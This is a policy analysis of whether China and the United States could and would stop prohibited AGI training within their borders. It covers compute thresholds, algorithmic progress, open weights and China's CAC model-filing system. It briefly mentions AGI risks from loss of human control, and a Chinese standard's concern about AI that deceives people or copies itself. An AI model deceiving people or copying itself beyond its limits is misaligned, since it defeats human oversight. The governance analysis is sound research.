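# Whether China and the United States Would and Could Police Their Own AGI Developers

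## Why it matters whether a rival state polices its own AI developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mostly use the term for a system that also works across a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. Some researchers expect AGI, or the stronger systems it could help build, to cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control, and they want governments to be able to forbid dangerous AI projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban led by the United States and China and argue that it must cover every country. By their estimate, if only the United States had paused, the nearest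 Chinese company would have caught up in about six months.

China and the United States matter most because they hold most of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems, about 90% according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Up to now the United States has tried to hold China back mainly by denying it advanced chips, which does not require the Chinese government's cooperation. Force is a poor substitute, since even a country with huge advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, as James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. If chip restrictions stop working, then, each state depends on the other to stop dangerous projects on its own soil.

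### Training, compute and open weights

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Specialised chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text and other data to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems or behaving as its developer wishes.

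Compute is the processing power used in AI development. Analysts measure it in chips, often using Nvidia's H100 as the unit, or in total operations. The largest training runs use on the order of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to identify the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

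Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model's weights are a file, about one terabyte for the largest published models, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Even if the developer has kept the weights private, a government that destroyed every copy could not prove it to another government; Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state that wants to keep a dangerous model out of the world therefore has to act before training ends.

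### How falling costs weaken chip denial

Denying China chips has real effects today. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for the research group Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief*, that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. However, Stewart (2026), in another issue, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Smuggling defeats the policy only if enough chips get through, but the number needed keeps falling.

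It falls because developers find better methods and better data, so that the same capability takes fewer operations to reach. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by first placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, which they built from scores on 38 tests. They then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

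C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F the number of operations in its training, k the gain in capability from more compute, and b the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, based on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, is 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

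Suppose some dangerous result takes 10^26 operations now and the sixfold rate continues. The table's last column converts operations into time on 1,000 H100s, assuming each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed.

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | about 16 months |
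| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | about 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | about 13 days |

On these numbers, an organisation with 1,000 chips could not practically achieve the result today, but in two years it would need less than three months of computing to do so. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Together with the fall in the computing each run needs, this means that the number of such training runs one quarter's new chips could support rises about fifteenfold a year.

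Denial keeps some of its value. Any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, but the cost of the most advanced AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, so a country short of chips can stay behind the leader indefinitely. That helps a government worried about losing its lead. It helps much less if AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, no matter who reaches it or when, which is the assumption behind a ban on AGI.

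### How far to trust the extrapolation

The sixfold figure is a central estimate with a very wide margin of error. Across the three LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall per year. They treat capability as one number, though models differ in what they are good at, and they assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. The table also depends on the past rate holding for three more years.

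Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year for models of fixed size with fixed data. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of three. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett also work, finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It counts only what it takes to match a level that someone has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that all such estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistics. The choice of estimate matters a lot for policy, because the 80-day run on 1,000 chips is seven and a half years away at 1.6 times a year, a little over three years at three, two years at six, and less than a year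 at sixty.

The assumption about scale has drawn the most direct challenge. An earlier study estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the main innovations of that period from small language models to measure each one's contribution. Their measurements, combined with estimates from the literature, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. Much of the rest came from innovations that improve efficiency more as training grows. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of the same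 pattern, in which a technique that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations might save three quarters at 10^25.

If this holds generally, methods that large companies discover help small groups less than the table implies, and the table's lower rows are too pessimistic. It is hard to say how much less, because the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (individual weights), so any estimate for the range between 10^23 and 10^26 operations is an extrapolation.

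Another omission has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model, because the compute used to train the stronger model would distort the count. But a group breaking a ban can learn from any model with open weights without having to supply the compute that trained it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run. Compute is still perhaps the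 most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

That qualification protects the leader's position more than it protects the ban. A company at the frontier pays for thousands of experiments to learn what works, while a follower who reads, copies or steals the answer pays mainly for the final run. The day after the statement, backslashN (2026) opened a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform*, noting that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calling it bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. If the strongest model of mid-2026 took 3×10^26 operations, and methods have since improved threefold, a copy would still take 10^26. By that reasoning, the top row of the table fairly describes the present, and the dispute is over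 how soon the lower rows will apply.

### Territorial policing

Territorial policing means that a state finds and stops prohibited AI development within its own borders. A government has an advantage here that no foreign power can match: it can demand records, enter buildings, cut off electricity and arrest people. The advantage grows as projects shrink, because smaller sites are also harder to spot from abroad. For one state to rely on another's policing, four conditions have to hold:

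- The state knows who is building what.
- It can stop them, which takes legal authority and officials able to use it before training is complete.
- It wants to stop them, its own military and state laboratories included.
- Its rival can tell that it is doing so.

The arrangement fails if any one of these conditions is not met. A government may have excellent information about its companies but no law under which to act, or it may have every power it needs but a reason to ignore what they do. The last condition is hard to meet even for an honest government, because it has to show a suspicious rival that something does not exist. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's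 military and commercial secrets in depth. The last two conditions also depend on each other. A state that holds back alone risks falling behind, as Barnett points out, so a government that cannot see its rival's restraint has less reason to maintain its own.

In private evasion, a developer breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. In state cheating, the government itself secretly runs, exempts or tolerates a prohibited project. The host government and its foreign rival both want to stop private evasion, so better policing or a tip from a foreign intelligence service can solve the problem. More police power does not help against state cheating, because those who command the police are breaking the rule. A foreign agency that discovers a hidden cluster of chips may be unable to tell whether the host government knew about it, and a government caught cheating has every reason to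 blame a private firm.

Even if China and the United States both policed their own AI developers, developers in other countries would not be covered. Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the two without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years, as the next most advanced country caught up. But they also think the two could together bring nearly every other state into the pact. If China and the United States did not police their own developers, other states would have little to join.

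### Three test cases

What counts as prohibited depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs above 10^22, and allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Any such rule can be tested against three cases.

In case A, a leading company trains a prohibited model in a publicly known data centre and never releases it. Enforcement then depends on whether officials know what the chips inside are doing. Companies already routinely withhold strong models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026, and that the newest scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Those models were legal, but they show that a government that first examines models at public release may miss a company's strongest one.

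In case B, a small group trains a prohibited model on 1,000 chips in rented space. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price the chips would cost about $31 million to buy, and renting them for a few months would cost much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, so the group needs one part in 20,000 of it. Its chips would pass 10^24 operations in about a month. In about four months, they could match the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of early 2025 that took about 4×10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is out of the group's reach for now, so case B is the case most sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress.

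In case C, a military or state laboratory trains the model in secret. The government knows about the project and could order it to stop, but lacks the will to do so. Barnett expects that states which see a ban coming might stockpile chips, and that they may refuse to open their existing military data centres to inspectors. A government with no such project would face the same suspicion, and could dispel it only by letting its rival inspect its facilities.

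## Four views on whether China and the United States would do it

Published opinion on whether the two governments would meet these conditions falls roughly into four positions. The first is that Beijing can police its developers and has its own reasons to do so. The second is that Beijing can, but would spare the companies and institutions it values. The third is that neither government has agencies fit for the job, and the fourth is that the United States is the weaker enforcer. Most of the people cited here were writing about safety tests, a slowdown or diplomatic talks rather than a ban on AGI, and their arguments do not always apply to a ban.

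### Beijing can do it and has its own reasons to

The fullest case for this view concerns a milder measure than a ban. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could require its leading developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy a company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, such as help with building biological weapons, and commits itself to precautions if the tests find them. California, New York and the European Union have adopted versions of the idea. The argument that China could and would do the same runs as follows:

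1. China's leaders already say that they want to catch AI dangers early. Xi Jinping has called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the national emergency plan of 2025 puts AI incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.
2. Regulators already make AI companies prove things about their models. Before a chatbot reaches the public, its developer has to filter the training data and test the model against a list of 31 content risks, many of them political.
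3. A state that can enforce detailed censorship tests can also enforce tests for danger.
4. An AI catastrophe would kill Chinese citizens and threaten China's rulers, so a cheap measure that makes one less likely serves the rulers' own interests.

The paper defines a catastrophe as any event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This matches the most severe tier in China's relief plan for natural disasters, so Chinese officials would not have to adopt a foreign definition.

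Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher on Chinese AI regulation, reaches a similar conclusion about the law in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. China makes developers file certain AI services with the regulator before release. According to Hogue-Spears, extending this pre-release assessment from what a model says to what it can do "requires no new legal theory", and regulators would only have to set standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a company must submit.

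As for motive, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, Emily Otto thinks that both countries share an interest in keeping control. If AI systems began to design their own successors and the process went wrong, Otto expects that either government would frantically try to stop it. But in this scenario the governments act once they realise that something has gone wrong, which would be too late for a ban.

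On this view, all four conditions can be met. The filing system can give Beijing knowledge and leverage, and self-preservation gives it the will. Binding domestic rules would also give American officials evidence besides speeches, which would help with the last condition, that a rival can tell whether the policing is happening. Supporters of this view accept that Beijing has not yet used its power this way. As of late 2025, no leading Chinese company had published a frontier safety policy, and DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing.

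The most direct objection is that the existing rules apply only once a company offers a service to the Chinese public. Hogue-Spears explains that they leave out research and internal tools, so the company in case A, which never releases its model, would have nothing to file. Supporters can reply that the state already looks beyond what its filing rules cover. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. But those talks were about who abroad could use the models, and Hogue-Spears sees little sign that Beijing means to halt development. So far, Beijing has tended to speed it up within boundaries the state controls.

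An official can read a chatbot's answer and see whether it breaks a political rule, but it takes specialists to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. A developer whose chatbot fails a censorship test can also filter the offending answers and release the chatbot, while a ban on AGI would make the developer give up the model. China's censorship testing is therefore good evidence that its regulators can impose expensive testing, but weaker evidence that they would order a leading company to stop training.

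Some of the government's own advisers would oppose such an order. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He was rejecting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. That position leaves room for mandatory danger tests but much less for a ban, unless Beijing came to see AGI itself as untrustworthy.

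### Beijing could do it but would enforce selectively

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty called *A Narrow Path* that would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would enforce it and could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Under the plan, these regulators are meant to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". One objection is that no Chinese regulator has such independence or could get it under the present political system.

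On this view, an agency in a one-party state can restrain a company or ministry only while the Party leadership backs it. Those companies and ministries also have influence with the leadership, because they bring growth, prestige or military strength. When one of them resists, the regulator cannot appeal to a court or legislature, so it gives way. It might do so gradually, first letting a company under-report one training run, then accepting a test in which the model performed below its real ability. After enough concessions, a laboratory could be close to building a prohibited system, with the regulator either unaware or complicit.

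Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, so an AI company that brings both to a province can expect officials there to protect it. During the campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. If provincial officials hid a company's training run from Beijing, one part of the Chinese state would be deceiving another, so the case would not clearly be either private evasion or state cheating.

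On this view, the government does not meet the condition of wanting to stop everyone. It would enforce strictly against the small group in case B, might not act against a favoured company in case A, and would not act against the military laboratory in case C, the case that would worry Washington most.

American officials add a strategic motive. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and warns that the country could lose it by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, has said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the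 race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If Chinese leaders see the stakes the same way, they would have a strong reason to let their best laboratory continue while the Americans stopped.

However, these warnings mostly concern a slowdown by the United States alone. They show that China would gain by continuing while the United States slowed down, but not that China would break an agreement binding both countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown and says the "toughest dilemma" is what to do if China and other adversaries choose not to slow down too.

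Evidence about China's record on agreements is more relevant, but thin. James Lewis, in the comments by Lewis and colleagues, says that none of China's past commitments has particularly come to fruition, but he does not single out any about AI. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, American diplomats complain that China uses dialogue for political gain, citing climate talks it broke off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The same article cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior party. The memory of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century makes officials wary of deals that could fix China in second place. This wariness might lead China to sign and cheat, but it might equally lead China to refuse to sign,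 which would at least be visible.

One answer to the independence objection is that enforcement can work without independent regulators. China's civil nuclear regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, yet by most accounts the sector is well run. Competent agencies, a degree of openness and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency substitute for independence. In the pollution case, evasion subsided after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. If China's leaders really wanted to stop AGI projects, they could do the same, and they might act faster than a government that has to defend its actions in court.

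Defenders of the objection can reply that the leadership and the inspectors want the same thing from a nuclear power station, since nobody gains from an unsafe reactor. A secret AGI project, by contrast, could seem to offer an enormous advantage, and then the leadership itself would need restraining. The incentive to cheat could also grow after a treaty took effect, because China would lose less by breaking it once it no longer depended on foreign chips and markets. The United States is already closer to self-sufficiency and faces the same temptation now. In Qi's article, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, explains American suspicion by saying that the United States always assumes other countries will do to it what it would do to them.

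### Neither government has the institutions

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, focuses on organisation rather than motives. Its central idea is the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who best understand how to test an advanced model often have no power to act on the results, and the officials who have that power cannot carry out the tests.

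The briefing divides the governance of advanced AI into five functions: testing models, reviewing them for national security, weighing the consequences for industry, conducting diplomacy and obtaining political authorisation. In the United States, different bodies handle these functions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the government. But it relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot license a model or block its release. The security agencies have more influence in Washington, but their work focuses on cyber operations, adversaries and threats. Judging what a new model can do, or how its use would change the risk, requires regular contact with the leading developers, which the Asia Society thinks only CAISI really has.

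China divides the work differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls which AI services reach the public, but it specialises in online information. Bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test for dangerous capabilities but have no regulatory power. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for China's equivalent of CAISI, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing itself. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct any of the others.

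In case A, suppose a government tester suspects that a company's unreleased model has crossed a prohibited line. In the United States, the tester has seen the model only because the company agreed, and can only make recommendations. In China, a laboratory might reach the same suspicion, but it would have to persuade an agency with other priorities, and possibly several, before anyone ordered the company to stop. Training would continue in the meantime. The gap therefore weakens two of the conditions, because a government may fail to recognise a dangerous project and may be slow to stop one it has recognised.

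According to the Asia Society briefing, mistrust and competition are fundamental, but bureaucracy helps explain why an agreement between leaders may still produce nothing that works. Politics keeps the bureaucratic problems from being fixed. Xi has balanced AI responsibilities among senior leaders rather than putting the whole subject under a single chain of command, and American agencies lose many of their leaders whenever the presidency changes hands. The two governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the diplomats and White House staff who ran it lacked deep technical knowledge and authority over advanced models, and the channel did not survive the change of administration.

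Events since June give some support to critics of this view, who argue that leaders can build working institutions if they want them. In September the two countries agreed to continue talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November Bessent said that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Asia Society itself describes one place where the gap has narrowed. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting.

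According to the briefing, written before these talks, endorsement by leaders "produces a channel, not a process" if no capable agency backs it. A hotline lets one government tell the other about an accident, but it gives neither an office that can examine a company's model and shut the project down. Governments spent years building their nuclear regulators, and AI developers are moving faster than that.

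Another objection is that a ban may need less expertise than this view supposes. The gap in expertise matters most for a rule about what a model can do. To enforce Scher and colleagues' limits on operations and chips, an inspector needs to know how many chips are in a building and what they have computed, but not whether the resulting model could design a weapon. The police could enforce much of such a rule with help from engineers. But the limits have to fall as algorithms improve, and someone with expertise has to decide by how much and persuade the authorities to adopt the change.

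### The United States is the less reliable enforcer

Americans have doubts about China, but there is also a case that the United States would be the weaker enforcer, based on the kind of rules it has, how easily a president can change them, and what its leaders say about regulation.

China published its release rules in 2023. The United States put together its first controls on the most capable models in a single month, June 2026, through three steps that Hogue-Spears describes. An executive order set out a voluntary scheme in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while a White House official insisted that the company needed no permission. Hogue-Spears compares the two systems for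 business planning and does not say which government would better enforce a ban. But the contrast supports the view that an American developer determined to go ahead would face requests and improvised orders more often than settled law.

A US president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. The Trump administration repealed several of the previous administration's executive actions on AI in January 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, and in June it turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, according to the Asia Society. The objection that Chinese regulators lack independence therefore applies to some extent to Washington too. However, Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that federal work on AI safety has narrowed to cybersecurity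 and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because officials recognise that catastrophic harm could arise in these areas. They are also the areas of safety work that a ban on AGI would need most.

American leaders also see regulation as helping China. Trump has said that regulating AI could allow China to overtake the United States, and that the leading nation "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves. Even after agreeing to the alert system with Xi in September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. On this evidence, the United States would lack the power to stop developers, the will to use it, or both.

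Several Chinese analysts doubt American sincerity, but they discuss motives rather than American law. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert whom Qi quotes in the state-run Global Times, expects no American company to really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, regards warnings about runaway AI as a cover for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming lead. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports that other experts told the newspaper that anxiety about China is distorting Washington's priorities. These views all come from a newspaper run by one of the two rival states, and Ma's prediction is about whether companies will slow down, not whether the American government could force one to stop.

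The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is the best evidence that the US government could police its own developers. The order came three days after Anthropic released its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within a week of their release. The controls stayed in force for 18 days. Voluntary cooperation also had some effect, since OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks while testing continued.

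Those who doubt the United States can answer that both episodes concerned finished models that were about to be released to customers. The order restricted foreigners' access, and a similar order might not cover a company that trained a model in the United States and kept it there, as in case A. OpenAI had little to lose from a short delay that ended in a release. A company told to abandon its most valuable project would have far more reason to fight the order in court or wait for a friendlier president.

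### The factual disputes between the four views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead. Much of it turns on questions of fact:

- **Reach before release.** Can Chinese regulators find and stop the training of a model that no member of the public will ever use?
- **Favoured actors.** When Beijing forbids an activity, does it enforce the ban against companies with powerful protectors, against provincial governments and against its own military?
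- **American legal power.** Does any existing law allow the US government to halt training inside the country, and would an order survive the courts and a change of president?
- **Necessary expertise.** Does enforcing a ban require officials who can judge what a model is capable of, or is it enough to count chips and operations?
- **Perceived stakes.** Do leaders in each country see AGI mainly as a threat to their own power or as a prize, and would either keep a secret project going while the other stopped?
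- **Detection.** Could each government discover the other's cheating early enough for the discovery to matter?

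## What China's registration and filing rules can and cannot stop

Chinese regulators' power to stop the training of a model that the public will never use depends first on what their rules cover. China has no general AI statute. Three regulations from 2022 and 2023 require companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and, for chatbots and similar services, to submit the model for testing.

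### How a register became a release gate

The register dates from March 2022, when provisions took effect on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or articles an app shows each user. A company had to file if its service had "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", official terms for anything that can spread opinions widely or move people to act together. It had ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers about the procedure in 2024. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise infers from the deadline that the drafters wanted a record of services already running, not a permit.

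Provisions on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, extended the same duties to software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. They also covered companies that supply this technology to other businesses. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business customers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies then issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires anyone providing a generative AI service with public opinion properties to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 provisions. Read literally, this would let a company launch a chatbot and file it ten working days later.

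In practice, regulators built a stricter system. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the old algorithm filing was largely a formality, but that the CAC had added a second filing for generative models, in which officials test the model before release. This second filing had no official name, and one lawyer said the practice had come first and formal lawmaking might follow. By 2026 it had become routine. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for businesses (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes a "dual filing" requirement in which companies file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with the provincial office.

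Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the procedure worked like licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, because officials get access before release and can keep a model offline.

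### One chatbot's route through filing

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company works out which procedure applies. An app that only calls someone else's filed model needs a simpler registration with the local CAC office. A company offering its own model to the public needs the full filing.
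2. It enters the algorithm in the central CAC's online system.
3. It checks its training data and the model's answers, and writes a security self-assessment.
4. It sends the provincial office the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for its data annotators, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the officials.
5. Officials, or contractors working for them, question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
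6. The central CAC completes the filing. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on how much of the testing provincial offices do themselves and how much they leave to Beijing.
7. The authorities publish the filing, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in its product. Officials stay in contact with the company after launch.

The content of step 3 comes from the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published in 2024. A national standard with the same purpose followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as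 privacy. The last two are unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

The company must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. To test the model's output, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer 90% acceptably. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

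None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen or improving the model's own code. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps with biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that regulators worried about biological weapons could plausibly ask developers to include such tests in the self-assessment. These tests would need different pass marks, since a model that gave real help with a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster but would still score 90%. The tests would also come too late to enforce a ban on training, because examiners first see the model when it is finished.

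### The size of the register

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 generative models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, including 446 accepted that year, and local offices had registered 435 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The most recent official figures, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 services and 955 applications as of 31 October 2026. The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

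Local registration has grown faster still. Offices registered 68 applications in May and June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October. These figures suggest that the agency can process a lot of paperwork, but they don't show how closely anyone reads it. In 2024, when the numbers were far smaller, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving thorough review for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower the cost to companies.

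The totals also include only successful filings, because the CAC does not publish the others, so people outside the system cannot tell how many models it has kept from the public or why. According to one of the lawyers, a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time.

The register also leaves out many of the models that exist in China. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Sixty came from academic research institutions, and Bit Wise points out that these institutions may never have planned to offer a public service and so never tried to file.

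### What regulators have punished

The Interim Measures contain few penalties of their own. Article 21 refers most violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no matching penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The chips in case B would cost more than 20 times as much, so a fine of that size would not deter a well-funded project, though an order to stop might.

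Most enforcement has come through campaigns. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month drive against the abuse of AI. By its own count, in the first phase it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included chatbots offered without the required filing, tools for undressing people in photographs or cloning their voices without consent, and sellers of lessons in using such tools. Late in 2025 the CAC was concentrating on problems such as impersonation using AI, according to *China TMT* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird. At about the same time, the Beijing market regulator took up its first case of false advertising with AI-forged images of public figures, according to the bulletin's preceding issue.

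Regulators have penalized some companies just for failing to file. In 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing warned a small company for offering the public access to ChatGPT without an assessment or a filing.

Handling thousands of products in a few months is impressive for any regulator, but officials could find these products in app stores and search results because the offenders had to advertise to get customers. Such searches would not find a group that trained a model and told nobody. The offences also concerned what a product did to its users or displayed to the public, and none of these cases punished a developer for training a model.

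### Where the duties begin and end

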